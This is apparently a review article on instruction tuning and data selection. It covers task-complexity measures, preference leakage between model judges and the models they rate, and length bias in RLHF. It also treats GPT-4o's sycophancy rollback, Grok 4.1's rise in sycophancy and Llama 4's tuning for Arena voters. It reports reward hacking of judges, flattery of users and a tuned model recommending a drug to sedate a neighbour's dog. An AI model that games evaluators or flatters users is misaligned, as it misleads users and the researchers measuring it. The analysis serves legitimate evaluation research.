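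These are only two games with simple rules, but in them the content of the examples clearly decides what the model learns. The results also fit well with those from the poetry-trained models, which behaved normally when asked about US states. Hewitt and colleagues found that a model trained on mathematics problems used the style of its training data mainly for questions that resembled those problems. Narrow training seems to change behaviour strongly on prompts similar to the training data and only slightly on others. In Sokoban, the prompts with renamed commands were similar enough to the training prompts to trigger the learned behaviour.

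### How much information adaptation needs

Part of the disagreement comes from loose wording, since it is unclear what counts as "knowledge", "format" or a small amount of tuning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a quantity. They define the complexity of a task *T* at a target score δ as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches that score:

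$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

A program that solves 70% of grade-school word problems from nothing would have to cope with English, plan a solution and do arithmetic, so it would probably be very long. But suppose the program can use a language model with weights θ, and the weights don't count towards its length. This gives the conditional complexity, where $P_\theta$ is a program with access to the weights:

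$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

With a pretrained model available, the program may need only a short prompt. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks have high complexity without a pretrained model and low complexity with one.

No method can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, but the length of any program that reaches the score is an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues so wrote many programs and kept those with the best trade-off between length and score. Some contained a prompt with a few examples, some contained training data and tuned the model before using it, and others contained a small set of extra weights. The shortest programs usually contained prompts, the mid-length ones training data, and the longest ones extra weights.

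The programs use the model's predictions to compress prompts and training data. An ideal compressor of this kind needs about $N \log_2 \mathrm{PPL}$ bits for a text of $N$ tokens with perplexity $\mathrm{PPL}$. So 100 tokens take about 100 bits at perplexity 2 and about 200 bits at perplexity 4. Text that the model predicts well, such as another model's answers, therefore adds less to the length of a program.

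With a 545-byte program, Olmo3-32B scored 72.2% on GSM8K, a test on which none of the pretrained models scored above 29.6% without help. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%, and the largest programs did not improve on this by much. In English-to-French translation, a 499-byte program raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

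Other pretrained models needed far more information to reach their best scores. Olmo3-7B needed about 625 kilobytes on GSM8K and 3 megabytes on IFEval. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, stopped improving on GSM8K only at about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the model's full weights, so the program was probably a complete tuned copy of the model, and a much shorter program may exist.

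Once the developers had fully post-trained SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B, making the program longer than about a kilobyte hardly affected the score, because post-training had already stored the necessary information in the weights.

This largely reconciles the two sides. A tiny amount of information gives a large first improvement, as the LIMA and URIAL experiments found. Getting from a good score to the best possible one can take thousands of times more information, which is why Raghavendra and colleagues kept seeing gains from additional data. How much information is needed depends on the target score, which the original hypothesis didn't specify.

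It may also explain some of the ties between selection methods. Many different sets of examples can probably supply the first few hundred bytes of useful information, so a crude rule does as well as a careful one. The choice of examples should matter more when the goal is to gain the last few points on a difficult task.

But a short program can still teach a model more than style. About 25,000 words of uncompressed English fit in 151 kilobytes, enough for a short mathematics textbook. The program's length also doesn't measure the work of finding it. Producing one good prompt or a small set of weights may take a large dataset, so a model that needs little information may still need many examples.

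Besides making existing scores easier to reach, post-training raised SmolLM3's best GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8%. Either post-training added ability, or the pretrained model already had ability that none of the researchers' programs could bring out. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the post-training data for both models included the training data for GSM8K and IFEval.

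### Three meanings of "alignment"

The word "alignment" adds to the confusion. In the LIMA paper, it mostly means turning a text predictor into something that answers in the format of an assistant. Raghavendra and colleagues also apply it to skill at a task such as mathematics. In AI safety, it usually means that a system has acceptable values and behaves safely, even when someone tries to misuse it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by writing "adapted" instead of "aligned".

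The success of simple data selection is reasonable evidence that models have little to learn about chat format. The experiments on prompting and on training without instructions are consistent with this, and they don't depend on different selection methods performing equally well.

Simple selection methods provide weak and mixed evidence about whether fine-tuning teaches task skill. Random samples often do well, possibly because the data pools are redundant. Selecting the longest answers worked badly in mathematics and medicine, and targeted selection can clearly beat random selection. Results like these would be hard to explain if fine-tuning taught only a style of answering.

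Studies of simple selection rules provide almost no evidence about values and safety, because they mainly measured helpfulness, knowledge and accuracy. A rule that leaves those scores unchanged could still remove most of the safety examples. For instance, refusals are often short, so keeping only the longest answers would probably discard many of them.

Making a model's behaviour look safe can take little effort. URIAL raised Llama-2-7B's safety score from 1.57 to 4.29 out of 5 with three examples, one of which responds to a request for help with harming a friend. With eight examples, the score was 4.97. Gudibande and colleagues found that models tuned on ChatGPT's answers also became less toxic.

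LIMA shows the limits of this, because a model that has learned to refuse politely may still not recognise a harmful request. Its training set has 13 examples with harmful or toxic requests, and the tuned model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It tended to fail when the intent was implicit. For example, when a user asked what to slip into a neighbour's dog's food to make it sleep at night, the model recommended a drug.

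Later training can also undo safe behaviour. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe further tuning as the sum of two effects: a push from the new data and a rebound away from the model's current state. They predict a stronger rebound when earlier training was less varied, and their experiments on safety training were consistent with this. If they are right, a model trained on a narrow set of safety examples could test well but lose its safe behaviour when tuned further.

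But later training doesn't completely erase the effects of earlier training. Huang and colleagues trained models on safe behaviour, weakened that behaviour with other data and then repeated the safety training. The models relearned it faster than they had learned it the first time. A model's answers therefore don't fully show what tuning has changed inside it, and they are even weaker evidence of whether the model will stay safe after more training.

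## Training towards an evaluator's taste

A judge's bias matters more when a similar model has also graded or written the training data. This is common in research on data selection. DEITA learned to score quality from ChatGPT's ratings, and its main test was MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite long answers to much the same criteria that GPT-4 then used to compare the tuned models. The process can become a loop:

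1. A language model grades the examples in a pool or rewrites their answers.
2. A new model trains on the result and picks up its style.
3. A judge related to the first model compares the new model with its rivals.
4. Researchers publish the method that scored best, and other teams use it to build their own data.

If the grader and the judge reward the same traits, the loop favours methods that produce those traits, whether or not the answers are any better. This can happen even though each step is reasonable by itself and nobody is trying to please the judge.

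The last step also inflates scores through luck. If a team runs ten equally good methods once each, and scores are normally distributed, the highest score will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.8 points, as in Xia and colleagues' random samples for one model and data pool, the winner would look 1.2 points better than it is.

The table shows where taste can enter and what would reveal it.

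| Point of entry | How taste enters | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer | It gives high marks to a style, so the selected set contains more of that style | A random sample matched for length and format wins just as often |
| Rewriter | It adds its own wording and format to every answer | The gain shrinks with a judge from another family or on tests with answer keys |
| Judge | It prefers familiar or longer text | People who compare the same answers blind disagree with it in a consistent direction |
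| Benchmark | Its prompts mostly ask for open-ended writing | The ranking of methods changes on other tasks |

### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge favours models trained on its own answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers tuned base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged these "student" models on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

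On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o preferred its own Mistral student to Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons. When Gemini judged the same two students, GPT-4o's student won only 36.8%. To summarise such disagreements, let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge *j* gives student *i*, and $A_i$ the average of student *i*'s win rates under the two judges. The preference leakage score is

$$\mathrm{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{11}-A_1}{A_1} + \frac{W_{22}-A_2}{A_2}\right)$$

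Here GPT-4o's student averages 45.95 and Gemini's averages 54.05, and the score is 18.4%. When the students are about equally good, as these are, the score is close to the change in win rate from one judge to the other, which is 18.3 points here.

Over both benchmarks, the score for this pair of judges was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. Li and colleagues then added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, which gave 12 combinations of judge pair and student model. Eight scored above 10%, and the other four, which all paired Llama with GPT-4o or Claude, scored between −3.5% and 1.7%. The score measures only how far two judges disagree, not which one is biased. Three people also compared the students' answers to 100 questions, and when the judges were checked against their votes, Gemini looked the most biased and Llama the least.

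Leakage depends on how closely the judge is related to the model that wrote the data. The leakage score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were close relatives of the writers, such as GPT-4 Turbo for data by GPT-4o, and to 2.8% with more distant relatives, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. But it stayed at 19% to 22% when one student wrote the training answers for a second student, so a taste can pass from one student to the next. The score also rose with the related model's share of the training data, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared.

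SFT passed on the evaluator's taste much more than other methods did. Training on a related model's choices between pairs of answers scored 5.2%, and putting that model's answers in the prompt as examples scored −2.7%.

The judges did little better than chance at recognising their own students' answers. Yet BERT, a small language model trained as a classifier, was 82.4% accurate at identifying which of three students had written an answer, so the students' styles clearly differed. Style accounted for part of the bias. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the score for GPT-4o and a newer Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising the format had nearly the same effect. Mathematics questions showed the least leakage, as one would expect if style influenced the judges' scores.

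In data selection, leakage is mainly a risk when comparing answers by different writers. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote every answer in Alpaca, so leakage can't explain why the longest thousand beat the thousand with the highest grades. Leakage could have helped the longest thousand against LIMA's human-written answers when GPT-4 was the judge. But text-davinci-003 is at most distantly related to GPT-4, and PaLM-2, from another company, also preferred the longest answers.

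Li and colleagues' evidence of leakage on a public leaderboard is less convincing. Among about 40 models, the three Vicuna models, trained on ChatGPT conversations, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than in Chatbot Arena, which could easily be noise.

### Length gains in reinforcement learning

The same problem appeared earlier in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting point.

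In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the resulting gain was due to length. They used Llama-7B models and three preference datasets: WebGPT, with people's choices between long answers to questions; Stack, with votes on technical answers; and RLCD, with conversations and model-generated preferences. They sorted the answers into 20-token length bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. If training only makes answers longer, they move into higher-scoring bands, but the average score in each band stays the same.

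They then replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

This reward is 1 when the answer has the target length *L*, and falls as the length moves away from *L* in either direction. The win rates in the table are against the model before RLHF, as judged by simulated annotators based on OpenAI models.

| Preference data | Tokens per answer, before | Tokens, after normal RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, normal reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
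|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length-only reward did about as well as reward models trained on roughly 20,000 to 100,000 preferences. The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain, though, because few answers from before training fell into the same bands as answers from after it. The share was 15% with a stronger penalty, which kept the average answer to 120 tokens.

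Length alone doesn't fully explain the success of the length-only reward either. On WebGPT, it produced answers averaging 118 tokens, about half as long as those from normal RLHF. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer answers, at 141 tokens, but a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition, so the model must write more descriptively to reach the target length. Keeping the longest answers in a pool may likewise favour descriptive writing.

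Padding answers now works less well, because the leading judges of 2026 penalize it. But models can also be trained to exploit a judge's preference for surface traits other than length. Feuer and colleagues describe an 8-billion-parameter model that Arena-Hard's judge ranked above GPT-4 because it gave "verbose, didactic, blandly polite responses to every prompt". They call this stylistic reward hacking.

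### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The company withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

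The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and in some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse. OpenAI does not blame any single change, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone.

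OpenAI's standard evaluations before release found no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' reactions. It finished the rollout on April 25 and began rolling the model back on April 28.

This resembles the loop in data selection because the same kind of signal shaped both the training and the test. OpenAI's user trials also rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn those ratings was likely to do well.

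However, the approval came from real users instead of a language model, and the method was reinforcement learning instead of data selection. Keeping the longest answers is a single choice among existing texts. Reinforcement learning repeatedly generates new answers and reinforces the ones that score best, so it can exaggerate a trait well beyond anything in the original data.

Grok 4.1, which xAI released in November 2025, is a closer example of training towards an evaluator's taste, because xAI says it used reasoning models as reward models to improve traits such as style and personality. In a two-week trial, users chose the new version over the old one in 64.78% of comparisons, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 0.07 to 0.19 or 0.23, depending on the version, as Gizmodo's *They Updated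 Grok. It's Very Eager to Please* reports from the model card. xAI measured sycophancy and still released the model, so testing for it is not enough to prevent the release of a more sycophantic model. The figures don't show whether the reward models caused the increase.

### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

The votes in Chatbot Arena come from people, which avoids the biases of a model judge, but developers can still tune a model to please the voters.

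When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. The software developer Willison quotes Meta's post in *Llama 4*. LMArena, which runs the Arena, responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* describes the customised model's answers as longer and more engaging than the public version's, with many emoji.

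LMArena ranked the public version 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), though the gaps between models were often tiny. Meta had labelled its entry as experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid custom versions. But Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks.

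Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found a less visible problem. The Arena let developers test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score, and Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard.)

In a test of how much repeated submissions could help, the same model was entered in LMArena twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the gap is ordinary noise, since the confidence intervals overlap, but choosing the best of many scores exploits this noise. Each interval was about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10 if they are 95% intervals. The best of 27 identical models would then score about 20 points too high on average.

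LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and says it disappears as new votes come in after release. It also rejects a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants, because that figure depends on the assumed spread between variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* elsewhere gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants. LMArena adds that choosing the best of several different models is a legitimate use of a benchmark, which is fair as long as the differences are real.

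In the part of the study closest to data selection, Singh and colleagues varied the share of Arena conversations in the data used to tune a 7-billion-parameter model, while keeping the amount of training the same. As the share rose from 0 to 30% and then 70%, the win rate on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge, rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. The corresponding MMLU scores were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9.

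LMArena objects that Arena-Hard uses a model as its judge, so the experiment provides little evidence about human votes. The experiment is still relevant to data selection, where model-judged tests are common. But it doesn't prove that the model didn't really improve. Arena conversations show what people ask assistants, and training on them could make a model more useful without improving its knowledge of academic subjects.

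Publishing the best of many private scores is much like publishing the best of many selection rules. The customised Llama 4 is a different case because the main complaint was that Meta advertised the score of a model the public couldn't download.

### The harms

The most serious risk is that training will reward confident mistakes. People gave high ratings to models trained to imitate ChatGPT despite the models' errors, and GPT-4o preferred the less accurate of two models on GSM8K.

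Padding answers wastes readers' time and raises the cost of running a model. On WebGPT, RLHF more than doubled the average answer length, and nearly all of the measured gain in reward came from the added length.

The evidence that these methods make writing more uniform is mostly indirect. Model rewrites are more alike in style than the human texts they start from, and the BERT results show that student models pick up a recognisable style from their training data. If many developers train on answers from a few models and use similar judges, their assistants will probably sound alike, but none of these studies measured whether this is happening across the industry.

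Misleading scores can also misdirect research. Feuer and colleagues note that papers relying mainly on model judges often claim better reasoning, better accuracy or less harm, which such tests don't establish. Nobody seems to have estimated how much work has gone into selection methods that raise only judges' scores, but the poor record of selection methods against random samples on tests with answer keys suggests that it is a fair amount.

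### Approval and real preference

An evaluator's taste may partly reflect what users want. People chose Grok 4.1 over its predecessor and preferred the model trained on Alpaca's longest answers. Singhal and colleagues accept that length can be a legitimate goal, since a longer answer may be more informative. A method that raises a judge's scores may therefore please users too.

This holds only where models and people agree, and sometimes they don't. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same products, papers and films. The models picked GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges picked them 36% of the time. A developer who used those models to choose advertising copy would have moved away from what people preferred.

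Even a judge that matched people's votes perfectly would not solve the GPT-4o problem, because users liked the flattering model in the test. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure, and a data selection study that compares single answers can't measure it.

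### Remedies and their record

The usual remedy for leakage is to use judges from unrelated model families. *CoEval* (2026) drops any judge from the same company as the model it is testing. Awuni and colleagues found that same-family judges gave 6.7 points of extra support, which is more than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0. Changing the make-up of their panel altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel. Newer judges also favour their own families. *CAREBench* (2026) found modest leniency of this kind when Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judged answers for child safety.

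Choosing an unrelated judge doesn't remove a taste that all models share. In Żatuchin's analysis, models favoured their own text over other models' text by only 1.9 points, which is not statistically significant, and a five-point preference would very probably have been detected. Nearly all of the bias was towards model-written text in general. This is compatible with preference leakage. When both answers come from models, the shared taste mostly cancels out, so differences between model families become visible.

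Hiding the models' names does little to reduce self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that revealing the names reduced it by about 8%. Warning the judge doesn't help much either. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with human labels on pairs that included an answer from a related model. They measured bias as the rate of errors in the related models' favour minus the rate of errors against them, which came to 17.8 points. The bias was 18.3 with a warning and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Correcting the scores with a held-out set of similar comparisons reduced it to 7.3, but using a single correction for all cases increased it.

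Tests with answer keys guard better against rewarding style. SOS-Bench, by Feuer and colleagues, combines 19 of them, with 152,380 items on knowledge, instruction following and safety. The amount of SFT data and the variety of its prompts were the best predictors of a model's results on it, which is a reason not to judge tiny curated datasets by win rates alone. But tests with answer keys can detect only the failures they cover. OpenAI's evaluations included mathematics and coding, which would not reveal flattery.

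Comparing answers of similar length, as Singhal and colleagues did with length bands, shows whether a method offers more than longer answers. This works poorly when few answers overlap in length, and it can remove a real benefit if the extra detail is useful. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) avoids the second problem by measuring how often judges and people prefer the longer of the same two answers, and counting as bias only the amount by which the judges' rate exceeds people's.

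Random and longest-answer baselines take little work beyond the training runs. Zhao and colleagues recommend the longest answers as the default baseline for all instruction-tuning research. Beating that baseline on a judge benchmark is weak evidence if the new method only suits the judge better, so the comparison needs tests with answer keys as well. It also needs several seeds for every method, because repeating only the random baseline doesn't show how much the new method's results vary by chance.

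Researchers who try many selection rules could also retrain with the winning rule and test the resulting model on prompts they had not used to choose the rule. Chatbot Arena has taken a similar precaution since May 2025. If a developer tests more than ten versions before release, LMArena (2025) marks the published score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes.

Blind human checks are valuable but noisy. Awuni and colleagues had three researchers compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. They excluded one of the three for poor quality, and the other two agreed on only 266 pairs. Voters in the Arena also don't see the models' names, yet a model tuned to please them still did well. Expert testers who spent a long time talking to GPT-4o came closest to catching its sycophancy. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases on the basis of such impressions,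 even when user trials look good.
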